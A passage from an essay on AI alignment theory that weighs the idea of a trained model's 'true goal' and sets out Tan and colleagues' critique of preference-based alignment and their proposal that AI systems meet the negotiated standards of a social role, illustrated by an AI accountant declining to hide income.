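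People who talk of true goals can give up the formula and still make their main point. Soares predicted that training would leave a system with some definite aim, different from the intended one, and a short description that correctly predicts behaviour in new situations would be enough to confirm this. With enough dispositions and circumstances, the rival account can fit any behaviour after the event, so its supporters need to say beforehand which disposition a new situation will bring out. Which account is right may well differ between models, and even between stages of training, as it did with o3.

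### Standards for a role

Besides the idea of a true goal, Tan and colleagues want to replace a family of views they call *preferentist*: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and that an aligned AI should satisfy one person's preferences or some combination of everyone's. They trace these views to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory, which reached AI partly through reinforcement learning, and they don't include planning in this history.

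Part of their criticism is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot, and change them as circumstances change. Some values are also hard to put on one scale. A reward learned from someone's choices is therefore suitable only for narrow tasks in which the person is willing to trade one thing off against another.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. If a shop owner would prefer to hide some income, an AI accountant that satisfies the owner's preferences will help, unless somebody has given enough weight to other taxpayers' preferences. An AI that follows an accountant's standards will refuse, as a decent human accountant would, and nobody has to calculate whether the owner's gain outweighs the public's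 loss. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant rather than the user's wishes.

This gives up sufficiency, because a role brings obligations that no request mentions. An assistant asked for a tidy set of accounts is obliged not to commit fraud, even if the request doesn't say so. It also gives up most of checkability, because people would have to judge whether an assistant was as candid as it should have been, and Tan and colleagues expect them to disagree.

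The proposal keeps a weaker form of expressibility. People must be able to state the standards well enough to negotiate them, though they can use words such as "honest" and "fair", whose meaning the AI would have to learn. The proposal also keeps much of separability, because the standards exist before any particular request and don't depend on who makes it, even if people may renegotiate them later. Tan also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which says the specification should ideally come from collective deliberation, so the two proposals are more alike than they look.

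The proposal works best for roles that people already understand. Accountants, for example, have professional bodies, examinations and a long record of disputes about what a good accountant does. A general-purpose assistant that both writes code and discusses somebody's divorce has no such tradition, so its standards would have to come from people who are still finding out what they want from it.
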